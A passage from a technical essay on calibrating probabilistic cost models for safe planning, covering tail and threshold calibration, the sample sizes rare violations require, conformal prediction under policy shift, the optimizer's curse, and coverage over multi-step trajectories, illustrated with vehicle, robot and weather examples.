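The distortion is smaller when outcomes are more predictable. With little noise, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases. Reviewing collisions is therefore more informative if the state almost determines whether the vehicle will collide than reviewing extreme cases of a cost that is mostly noise. Selecting cases by the forecast is still safer, for example by checking every step with a stated violation risk above 5 per cent, whether or not a violation followed.

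### What proper scores miss in the tail

A proper scoring rule applied to all cases avoids the dilemma, since stating the true distribution gives the lowest expected score. But a model with a badly wrong tail can come very close to that score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for essentially every proper scoring rule. Write $\bar S(A, B)$ for the expected score of a forecaster who states $A$ when outcomes follow $B$. The proof mixes the true distribution $G$ with a small share $\lambda$ of a distribution $H$ that has a heavier tail:

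1. The forecaster states $F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)G + \lambda H$.
2. Because the rule is proper, this costs the forecaster at most
$$\bar S(F_\lambda, G) - \bar S(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(G,H) - \bar S(H,H)\big).$$
3. The bracket does not depend on $\lambda$, so the penalty shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does.
4. However small $\lambda$ is, $H$ dominates at high enough values, so $F_\lambda$ still has the wrong tail.

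Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together does not get around this result.

The tails constructed in the theorem are too heavy. For a cost, tails that are too light are more dangerous, and the CRPS barely penalises those either. Suppose ordinary costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one step in 1,000 has a cost of 100. A model that leaves out this catastrophe predicts an average cost of 0.5 when the true average is 0.6, yet its expected CRPS is only 0.04 per cent worse than that of the true distribution. As with ECE, a test that contains no catastrophe would almost certainly favour the model that leaves it out.

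Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need a high quantile or an expected shortfall (the average cost in the worst cases, say the worst 1 per cent) rather than the ultimate shape of the tail. The pinball loss can assess predictions of a high quantile, and a suitable score exists for predictions of expected shortfall and the quantile together. In the example, the true expected shortfall at the 1 per cent level is 10.9, but the model predicts 1.0.

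Another option is to give high costs more weight. Multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma. The threshold-weighted CRPS instead weights the thresholds at which it compares the predicted distribution with the outcome:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

With $w(z) = 1$ above a chosen cost $r$ and 0 below it, the score does not depend on how the model distributes probability below $r$, but it still uses every test case. The score is proper, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues it restored the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the climatological one and 0.575 for the extremist.

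The theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb also applies to weighted scores. Weighting helps little in the catastrophe example, where the expected scores with $r = 1$ are 0.0989 for the true distribution and 0.0990 for the model without the catastrophe. If no test outcome exceeds $r$, the score reduces to $\int_r^\infty (1-F(z))^2\,dz$, which is lowest for a model that gives no probability to costs above $r$. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in simulated tests with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the tests increasingly favoured a forecaster with too light a tail over a better one with a heavier tail. In several of their comparisons, the ordinary logarithmic score detected differences at least as well as the weighted scores did.

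### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, by comparing how often costs exceed a high threshold $t$, and by how much, with what the model predicted. For a safety test the cost limit is a natural choice of $t$. The procedure is:

1. Count the test cases in which the cost exceeded $t$, and divide by the number the model predicted. This is the occurrence ratio,
$$\frac{\#\{i : y_i > t\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1 - F_i(t)\big)}.$$
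A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates how often costs exceed $t$.
2. For each case in which the cost did exceed $t$, compute the excess PIT,
$$Z_i^{(t)} = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}.$$
This is the stated probability of an exceedance no worse than the one that occurred, given that there was an exceedance.
3. Draw a histogram of the excess PIT values. It should be flat. Too many values near 1 mean that violations are more severe than predicted.
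4. Repeat with higher thresholds, as far as the data allow.

In the parked-van example, the model's predicted spread is half the true spread. The model predicts about 23 violations in 1,000 steps, but about 159 occur, so the occurrence ratio is 7. A violation with a cost of 2.5, against the limit of 2, has an excess PIT of 0.94. If the model were calibrated, 6 per cent of violations would cost more than 2.5, but 42 per cent do.

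Step 2 selects cases by outcome, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it also conditions the forecast on the cost exceeding $t$. If the model predicts the true distribution, costs above $t$ follow that distribution conditioned on exceeding $t$, so the excess PIT values are uniform. Step 1 uses every case, including those without a violation.

Both checks are necessary. If a model assigns every cost above the limit a tenth of its true probability, the excess PIT values are still uniform because the relative probabilities of small and large violations are right, but the occurrence ratio is 10.

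The "misinformed forecaster" of Allen and colleagues has the opposite fault. In each case, the cost follows an exponential distribution with a randomly drawn rate, and the forecast is an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn independently from the same source. Averaged over all cases, the forecasts predict the right number of exceedances at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But very high costs arise mostly in cases where the true average cost is high, and the forecasts don't identify those cases. As the threshold rises, the excess PIT values all move towards 1.

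In a simple version, the average cost is 1 in half the cases and 4 in the other half, and the forecaster guesses which by tossing a coin. Nearly all costs above 10 come from cases with an average of 4, but the forecaster stated an average of 1 in half of those. About 26 per cent of the excess PIT values are therefore above 0.95, when 5 per cent should be.

A model with uniform PIT values can also fail the tail check. The unfocused forecaster described earlier was too cautious about outcomes above 3. It gave them an average probability of 2.9 per cent, but they occurred in 1.7 per cent of cases, an occurrence ratio of about 0.6.

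Allen and colleagues found that one set of daily precipitation forecasts underestimated extremes, which is the dangerous direction of error. They used 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 112 European stations. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1 per cent better and would have passed the usual checks, but their tails were too light at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

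Allen and colleagues judge the extreme value forecasts calibrated in the tail, but a formal test rejected uniform excess PIT values at 5 and 10 millimetres, though not at 15. The test assumes that all pairs are independent, and rain at neighbouring stations on the same day is unlikely to be independent, so I give more weight to their plots than to these rejections.

### A calibrated tail can still be wrong in dangerous states

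Tests of tail calibration usually average over states too, so a model can pass them and still be wrong in particular states. In the stopping example, the model that predicts the pooled distribution for every stop has an occurrence ratio of 1 at every threshold, and its excess PIT values are uniform. It gives every stop a 0.3 per cent probability of overshooting by more than 4 metres. On slippery roads, 16 per cent of stops overshoot by that much, about fifty times as many as predicted.

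Allen and colleagues therefore suggest sorting the cases into bins by information available beforehand and repeating the tail checks in each bin. In their simulation, the climatological forecaster passed the pooled check and clearly failed the binned one. For a vehicle, one bin would hold the dangerous states and another the rest. The tester can then see whether violations in dangerous states are more frequent than predicted and whether they are more severe.

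### Training for a calibrated tail

If the tail check fails, the designer can include it in the training loss. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using wind speed forecasts at 124 British weather stations. They set the threshold at 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, and added to the CRPS a penalty that combines the errors in occurrence and severity. They also tried adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of this penalty. The table compares the results with training on the CRPS alone, for a simple model that outputs a truncated normal distribution.

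| Addition to the training loss | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-miscalibration penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |

The original model was well calibrated overall, but it gave too little probability to very high costs. The direct penalty improved the tail more than the weighted score did, but it also worsened predictions elsewhere much more. The weighted score achieved about two thirds of the tail improvement with little loss elsewhere, so it looks like the better choice unless the planner uses only the tail.

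The conflict arises because a truncated normal distribution has too few parameters to fit ordinary and extreme winds at once. If a model could represent the true distribution, that distribution would minimise both the score and the penalty. However, Wessel and colleagues report that more flexible neural networks, including a generative model with no fixed distribution shape, also failed the tail check when trained on the CRPS alone. They also found that penalising only the errors in severity made the forecasts much worse by every other measure, because forecasts could then get the frequency of extreme winds wrong without increasing the penalty.

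### Threshold calibration

A planner with a cost limit $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ permits an action if the predicted probability of staying within the limit, $F_X(d)$, is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The planner tends to permit actions whose risk the model underestimates, so errors that cancel out over all actions may not cancel out over the permitted ones.

Suppose that every available action has a normally distributed cost with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 1.4 below the limit. Each action then has a true violation risk of 8.1 per cent, so a planner with a 5 per cent tolerance should reject them all. If the planner uses the unfocused forecaster, the predicted risk is 21 per cent for half of the actions and 4.4 per cent for the other half. The planner permits the second half, and these actions violate the limit nearly twice as often as predicted, even though the PIT values over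 all actions are exactly uniform.

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, define a property that rules this out. A model is threshold calibrated if its PIT value $Z$ is uniform among the cases on either side of any such decision rule:

$$P\big(Z \le c \mid F_X(y_0) \le \alpha\big) = c \quad \text{for every } y_0,\ \alpha \text{ and } c.$$

The consequence for the planner follows in three steps:

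1. Since the condition holds for every $\alpha$, $Z$ is independent of the stated probability $F_X(d)$.
2. The cost stays within $d$ exactly when $Z \le F_X(d)$. Among all cases where the model states a probability $q$ of staying within the limit, the cost therefore does so with probability $q$.
3. The violation rate among permitted actions equals their average stated risk, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

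Sahoo and colleagues state a more general theorem that a model correctly predicts the average loss of every rule of this form, whatever the costs of the two kinds of error, if and only if it is threshold calibrated. To achieve threshold calibration, their algorithm repeatedly searches for the $y_0$ and $\alpha$ with the largest error, splits the cases there, and recalibrates each part separately with isotonic regression. The number of rounds needed to bring the error below $e$ grows no faster than $1/e^2$. This guarantee applies to the recalibration data, so a tester still has to check the result on new cases.

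A tester with one fixed limit can begin by splitting actions into those the planner would permit and those it would reject. In the example, 9 per cent of the permitted actions have costs above their stated 0.95-quantile, when about 5 per cent should, which reveals the error. The rejected actions are harder to check because the vehicle does not normally carry them out.

Sahoo and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers average loss, not individual decisions. The pooled model in the stopping example is threshold calibrated because it makes the same prediction for every stop and its average violation rate is correct for any margin. Yet a vehicle using this model still hits the van on a third of slippery stops.

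A designer who expects some miscalibration can also make the decision rule stricter. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the best conservative threshold for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient, given a bound on the maximum or expected calibration error. That bound is hard to obtain when violations are rare.

### How many cases a test needs

All these checks depend on the number of violations in the test. To estimate a violation rate $p$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about

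$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{p\,r^2}$$

independent cases. For a rate of 1 per cent and an error of at most a fifth, this is about 9,500 cases, with around 95 violations among them. A rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 96,000 cases, because the required number of violations hardly changes.

A tester needs fewer cases to show that a rate is low if no violations occur. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 cases is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. So a tester who sees none in 300 cases can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases without a violation. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 470 cases in total to support the 1 per cent bound.

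The occurrence ratio has the same weakness. If a model predicts four violations in a test and eight occur, the ratio is 2, but a calibrated model would see eight or more about 5 per cent of the time. Severity is even harder to check, because only violations contribute excess PIT values. With 20 violations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the uniform one, rejects calibration at the 5 per cent level only if that gap exceeds 0.29. The true gap in the parked-van example is about 0.4, so 20 violations would often be enough to detect it, but subtler errors would go unnoticed. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also cautions that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

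These figures count independent cases. Since consecutive steps are correlated, the number of episodes is often a better guide than the number of steps.

The tester can get by with much less data when the rare outcomes come mainly from a recognisable rare state. Suppose that 1 per cent of steps are dangerous and that 10 per cent of those lead to a violation. Estimating the 10 per cent rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 860 dangerous steps, which the tester would need about 86,000 steps of ordinary driving to collect. The tester can instead set up 860 dangerous situations on a test track, provided that they resemble the ones the vehicle will meet on the road.

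## Does calibration survive a change of policy?

Calibration on average usually does not survive a change of policy. Every coverage figure is an average over the states and actions that some policy produced. A new policy visits different states and takes different actions, even if the physics and the model stay the same. In the stopping example, if a new policy raised the share of slippery stops from 2 to 20 per cent, the coverage of the pooled model's 90 per cent intervals would fall to 80 per cent.

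A model that is calibrated for every state and action does not have this problem, because its coverage is the same for any mixture of states and actions. For other models, a change of policy can raise or lower coverage. A policy that avoided slippery roads altogether would raise the pooled model's coverage to 91 per cent.

### The same model under larger movements

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measured the effect on data from a real robot arm. It used a published world model, without retraining, to predict numerical features of the next camera image from earlier images and the arm's next movement. The data were 192 transitions from 15 episodes in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded things. The model's errors tended to be larger when the arm moved further (correlation 0.80).

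To simulate a change of policy, they gave each transition a rank $g$ by size of movement, from $g=-1$ for the smallest to $g=1$ for the largest. They drew calibration cases with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$ and test cases with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the two distributions are the same. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the largest movements are about 20 times as likely in the test data as in the calibration data. For each $\lambda$ they set 90 per cent intervals by split conformal prediction on 500 calibration draws, measured coverage on 10,000 test draws, and repeated this 50 times.

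| Strength of shift, $\lambda$ | Coverage, ordinary intervals | Coverage, reweighted intervals | Effective sample size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the ordinary intervals missed 45 per cent of outcomes instead of 10 per cent. However, the experiment only simulated the shift by resampling, and no robot ran a new policy. The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions. The experiment therefore shows how much a change in the mix of transitions alone can lower coverage, but it does not test the intervals on new transitions.

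### Weighted conformal prediction

The reweighted intervals in the table use a method that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction counts every calibration error equally. The weighted version gives more weight to errors from states and actions that are more common under the new policy:

1. For each calibration case, compute $w(x_i)$, the probability density of its state and action under the new policy divided by the density under the old one.
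2. For a new case $x$, turn the weights into shares,
$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)},$$
and assign the remaining share to an infinite error, which stands for the new case's own unknown error.
3. Sort the errors and add up their shares from the smallest error upwards. The threshold is the error at which the total reaches $1-\alpha$.

The intervals then have average coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under the new policy, provided that outcomes depend on the state and action in the same way as before and that the old policy had some chance of reaching every state-action pair the new one can reach.

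In the stopping example, when the share of slippery stops rises from 2 to 20 per cent, each slippery stop gets a weight of 10 and each dry stop a weight of about 0.82. These weights raise the threshold from 1.70 to about 2.82 metres, which restores 90 per cent coverage on average over the new mixture of roads. However, the new intervals cover 99.5 per cent of overshoots on dry roads and only 52 per cent on slippery ones.

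Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. A simulated shift lowered the coverage of ordinary 90 per cent intervals from 90.2 to 82.2 per cent, and weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent. Because the true weights are often unknown, they also estimated weights by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from test cases. If the classifier gives a case a probability $\hat p$ of being a test case, the case's weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0 per cent.

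The classifier needs the new states and actions but not their outcomes. Mittal and Gupta estimated their weights in the same way and proved that errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In their experiment, it was below 1 percentage point. But the classifier's task was easy, because the distributions it had to distinguish differed only in the size of the movement, and its input was exactly that number. Two real policies can differ in many variables.

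### The state factor and the action factor

When the change of distribution comes from a change of policy, Mittal and Gupta show that the weight is a product of two factors:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often it takes action $a$ there. A designer who knows both policies can calculate the action factor exactly. In the earlier example with two actions, the old policy took the risky action on 10 per cent of steps. If the new policy always takes it, those steps get a weight of 10 and all others get 0. Reweighting the data then gives the true risk of 23 per cent instead of the pooled 5 per cent.

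The state factor is 1 if both policies start from the same states and the tester looks only at the first action. After that, different actions lead to different states, and the tester has to estimate how often the new policy visits each one. The tester could collect those states by running the new policy, but a log of consecutive states would also contain the outcomes that a dynamics model has to predict, so the tester could measure calibration on that log directly. Simulating the new policy avoids the run but relies on the model being tested. Reweighting is therefore most useful when states are easy to record but outcomes are not, for example when people have to label the costs by hand.

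### What reweighting costs

Large weights make the threshold depend on a few calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues measure the loss by the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal. In the stopping example it falls from 1,000 to about 380. In the robot experiment it fell from 500 to 73, which increases the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets from about 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Worst-case guarantees can suffer more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the largest weight is 21, so any bound that scales with the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

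Capping the weights raises the effective sample size but brings back the original error. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5 under the strongest shift, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage fell from 90.9 to 83.8 per cent. The cap gave too little weight to the largest movements, where the model's errors were largest.

Weighting cannot make up for states that the old policy never visited. For states it visited very rarely, an infinite interval can serve as a warning. A 90 per cent interval becomes infinite when the new case's weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight. Estimating the weights can hide this warning. One of the classifiers used by Tibshirani and colleagues sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to 0.99. In a safety test, a case given a probability of 1 may be a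 state unlike any in the calibration data, and the tester should report it separately.

The same problem arises for actions. If the old policy always brakes in a given state, its data contain no examples of steering there, however often the vehicle visits.

### Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost

A planner also changes the distribution in a way that is harder to correct, because it chooses actions based on the model's predictions. Suppose it compares ten actions that all have the same expected cost $c$. The model estimates each cost as $c$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Adding $1.28\sigma$ to an estimate gives an upper bound on $c$ that holds 90 per cent of the time.

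1. The bound for any one action fails when its error is below $-1.28\sigma$, which has a probability of 10 per cent.
2. The planner picks the lowest estimate, which belongs to the action with the most negative error.
3. The chosen action's bound therefore holds only if all ten errors are above $-1.28\sigma$. The probability of this is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.
4. The lowest of ten standard normal draws averages $-1.54$, so the planner underestimates the cost of its chosen action by $1.54\sigma$ on average.

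The effect grows with the number of actions.

| Actions compared | Chosen action's 90% bound holds | Average underestimate of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 35% | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 0.003% | 2.51σ |

Since all the actions here are equally good, the planner's choice does harm only when the planner compares the bound with a limit. If all ten actions have an expected cost just above the limit, each has a 10 per cent chance of a bound below the limit, and the planner will find at least one such action 65 per cent of the time. A test on randomly chosen actions would not reveal this, because each action's bound is correct 90 per cent of the time, so the tester has to check the actions that the planner picked.

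Similar actions tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect. If the errors of the ten actions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chosen bound holds about 60 per cent of the time and the average underestimate is $1.09\sigma$.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because errors then have less influence on the choice. Their correction (2007) reports an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options, 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart.

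They recommend a Bayesian adjustment that moves extreme estimates towards a typical value. If the true costs of actions vary around a known mean with standard deviation $\tau$, the planner multiplies each estimate's distance from that mean by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. In the example $\tau$ is zero, so every estimate becomes $c$ and the underestimate disappears. More generally, a bound that holds 90 per cent of the time given all the planner's estimates also holds 90 per cent of the time for the action it picks. This is again a form of conditional calibration, and it depends on the right prior distribution of costs.

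A cruder remedy is to use stricter bounds. If each of the ten bounds holds 99 per cent of the time, all ten hold together at least 90 per cent of the time, even when the errors are correlated. Malik and colleagues' planner samples 5,000 order sequences at each decision, so each bound would have to hold 99.998 per cent of the time for the same guarantee. Very few tests have enough data to check a quantile that extreme.

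Evaluating the chosen action with a second model, trained on separate data, removes the bias if the second model's errors average zero for that action. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this condition can fail even when the models are accurate and well calibrated on held-out data. In its simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could raise employment above what a random one achieved, yet a standard model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60 per cent.

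One cause they identify is regularisation, which prevents overfitting by pulling estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small on the old policy's data but can become large under a new policy, and a second model trained in the same way has the same bias. In a cost model, this bias would make the predicted costs of unfamiliar actions too low, and a planner that minimises cost would then favour those actions.

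### Underestimated costs during training

Many safe reinforcement learning agents use a cost critic instead of a planner's simulations. The critic is a learned function that estimates the total future cost of an action, and the agent adjusts its policy towards actions with lower estimates whenever it exceeds its cost budget. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this produces the same selection effect. If $Q(a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ and $\epsilon_a$ is an estimation error that averages zero, then

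$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \big(Q(a) + \epsilon_a\big)\big] \le \min_a Q(a).$$

Some algorithms use this minimum as part of the training target for earlier states, which passes the underestimate backwards through the task.

Gao and colleagues measured the error in the critic's cost estimates for two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, by comparing the estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In several environments, the estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training. This is consistent with the selection effect, but a critic that lags behind a changing policy could also underestimate costs.

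MICE stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduced constraint violations with little loss of reward. The extra cost deliberately biases the estimates towards caution in known dangerous regions, so they are not necessarily calibrated. The memory also contains only dangers the agent has already met.

### Choosing a whole policy

The selection effect also applies when a designer uses old data to choose between policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, consider an agent with a safe policy and a more rewarding but untested one. Reweighting the safe policy's data gives an estimate of the violation rate for any mixture of the two. A designer who picks the most aggressive mixture whose estimated rate is within the limit tends to pick one whose rate was underestimated by chance.

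Earlier methods do not solve this. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) allows the new distribution to depend on the model's training data, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the idea to agents that choose their own data over many rounds. Prinster and colleagues point out that the intervals from these methods are valid for a fixed policy, but using them to select the policy voids the guarantee.

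Their method limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does. If no action becomes more than $\beta$ times as common, the violation rate in the same situations can rise to at most $\beta$ times its old value. With an old rate of 5 per cent and $\beta = 2$, it is at most 10 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower, so the method starts near the safe policy and increases $\beta$ gradually. At each value it estimates the violation rate from the reweighted data, adds a margin, and stops before the result exceeds the allowed rate. It therefore cannot choose a much more aggressive policy because of a lucky estimate if a more cautious policy has already failed.

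The risk constraint averages over a given distribution of situations. It therefore suits a system that answers separate medical questions (one of the paper's test cases) better than a vehicle whose actions determine which states come next.

### How a safety filter changes its own data

A safety filter overrides a robot's action when it predicts danger, so switching it on changes the policy. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that compares each state its world model predicted with the state it then infers from the cameras. It uses recent differences between the two to set a radius around the next prediction, and intervenes if the worst state within that radius looks unsafe. Split conformal prediction on recorded trajectories sets a maximum for the radius.

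This use of conformal prediction assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can violate this assumption if the recordings contain no recovery actions:

1. The designer records trajectories and calculates the maximum radius from their errors.
2. In operation, the filter predicts danger and makes the robot pull back.
3. The robot then takes actions and reaches states that are missing from the recordings, where the model's errors may be larger.
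4. The maximum radius may now be too small, at a moment when the robot is already close to danger.

An earlier filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the filter often drove the arm into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover, and the arm stalled. The stalling did not occur in hardware tests that replayed recorded trajectories, which Cao and Bansal attribute to the replay. A test on recorded data can therefore miss how a filter changes the states a robot visits.

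Part of their method needs no exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next radius. Whatever the data, the fraction of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\eta)/(T\eta)$. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this is 17 percentage points after 100 steps, or about seven seconds on their hardware, and 1.7 points after 1,000 steps.

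This guarantee is an average over time, so the misses could all fall in the dangerous moments. It also requires that the radius can grow without limit. The complete filter has a maximum radius, so its guarantee still depends on exchangeability. That guarantee is also loose. With the hardware settings, it ensures only that in at least 75 per cent of trajectories the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45 per cent of steps, plus the correction for short runs.

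A designer can record new calibration trajectories with the filter switched on, so that they include recovery actions. But recalculating the maximum radius makes the filter intervene at different times, which shifts the distribution again. The final test therefore has to use new trajectories recorded with the finished filter.

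## What happens to calibration over many predicted steps?

A model can be calibrated at every step and still be badly wrong about the total cost over many steps, because the total also depends on how the errors at different steps are related. A cost budget applies to the total, so single-step tests cannot show whether a planner will stay within it.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a model predicts the cost of each of 100 steps. Every error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, exactly as the model states, so each step is calibrated. But errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, and errors $j$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^j$. The variance of the total error is

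$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{100} e_t\Big) = 100 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{99}(100-j)\,0.9^j \approx 1720,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 41.5. A planner that draws fresh noise at each simulated step assumes independence, so it gets a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Its 90 per cent interval for the total is ±16.4 and covers only 31 per cent of outcomes. A correct interval would be ±68.2. The total exceeds the planner's 0.95-quantile 35 per cent of the time instead of 5.

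Correlation between errors does not affect the expected total cost, because means add up either way. A limit on expected cost therefore requires only correct averages, while a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, like the one Jung and colleagues use, requires the right distribution of total cost.

Errors persist when the model doesn't account for something that lasts, such as a slippery surface that affects every step of a journey. In the example, the model could predict the next error as 0.9 times the last one, which would cut the standard deviation of its errors from 1 to 0.44. A model that used all past information correctly would have independent PIT values, so a tester can check for this fault by correlating each PIT value with the next one in the same episode. A PIT histogram doesn't record the order of the values, so it cannot show the correlation.

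The more direct test is to simulate many totals from the starting state of each held-out episode, under the policy that produced the episode, and compute the PIT value of the actual total. This gives only one value per episode, so the test needs many episodes.

### Coverage of each step and of the whole path

Some constraints depend on the worst moment rather than the total. For example, if a vehicle must never hit the van, driving safely for 99 steps does not make up for a collision on the hundredth. For such a constraint, the planner needs regions that contain the whole path.

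If each of 100 steps has 90 per cent coverage, the coverage of the whole path can be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the misses all fall in the same episodes. If the misses are independent, it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent. The union bound holds however the errors are related:

$$P(\text{at least one step misses}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate at step $t$. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses this bound to protect a path of $T$ steps, by calibrating each step at a miss rate of $\delta/T$. To cover 90 per cent of 100-step paths, each step then needs 99.9 per cent coverage. With normal errors, this makes the intervals twice as wide as ordinary 90 per cent intervals.

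The union bound is nearly exact when errors are independent, giving intervals of ±3.29 standard deviations where ±3.28 would be enough. Strongly correlated errors make these intervals much wider than necessary, and in the extreme case ±1.64 would be enough. The bound also needs a lot of data, because split conformal prediction at the 99.9 per cent level gives infinite intervals with fewer than 999 calibration trajectories.

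An alternative is to calibrate the largest error on each path. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves that this covers whole trajectories:

1. For each calibration trajectory, compute an error score at every step, such as the error divided by its predicted standard deviation.
2. Keep only the largest score on the trajectory.
3. Take the conformal quantile of these largest scores as the threshold for every step.

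A path stays inside its regions exactly when its largest score is within the threshold, so the guarantee holds if the trajectories are exchangeable. Nine calibration trajectories are enough for a finite 90 per cent region. However, if scores tend to grow along the path, a single threshold can make the early regions wider than necessary, because the late steps determine the threshold.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, tried both the union bound and a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that gives each step its own weight before taking the maximum. They calibrated on 1,000 trajectories, using 100 of them to choose the weights. The two approaches verified about the same level of safety in most tasks, and the union bound did better in one. They explain that the best weights were nearly equal because their bounds were similar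 from step to step. But equal weights alone would not make the approaches agree if errors were strongly correlated, so the result may not carry over to models with persistent errors.

Their safety theorem also assumes more than conformal prediction provides. It takes the share of starting states whose predicted regions contain nothing unsafe and multiplies it by the coverage, $1-\alpha$. This assumes that the coverage holds for every fixed starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states, and the misses could concentrate in the states that passed the check. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the share, instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$, avoids the assumption. If half of the starting states pass and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the product gives 45 per cent safety, but average coverage supports only 40 per cent.

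Regions for the whole path are a poor way to bound total cost. In the 100-step example, adding up the half-widths from the union bound gives ±329 for the total, almost five times the ±68.2 needed. A designer with a cost budget should calibrate the prediction of the total directly.

A path that is safe at every recorded step could still be unsafe in between. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends joint coverage to the times between samples, if the designer knows a limit on how fast the state can change. For any time between two samples, the method expands the regions at both samples to allow for this change, and the state must lie where the expanded regions overlap.

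### How much dependent test data is worth

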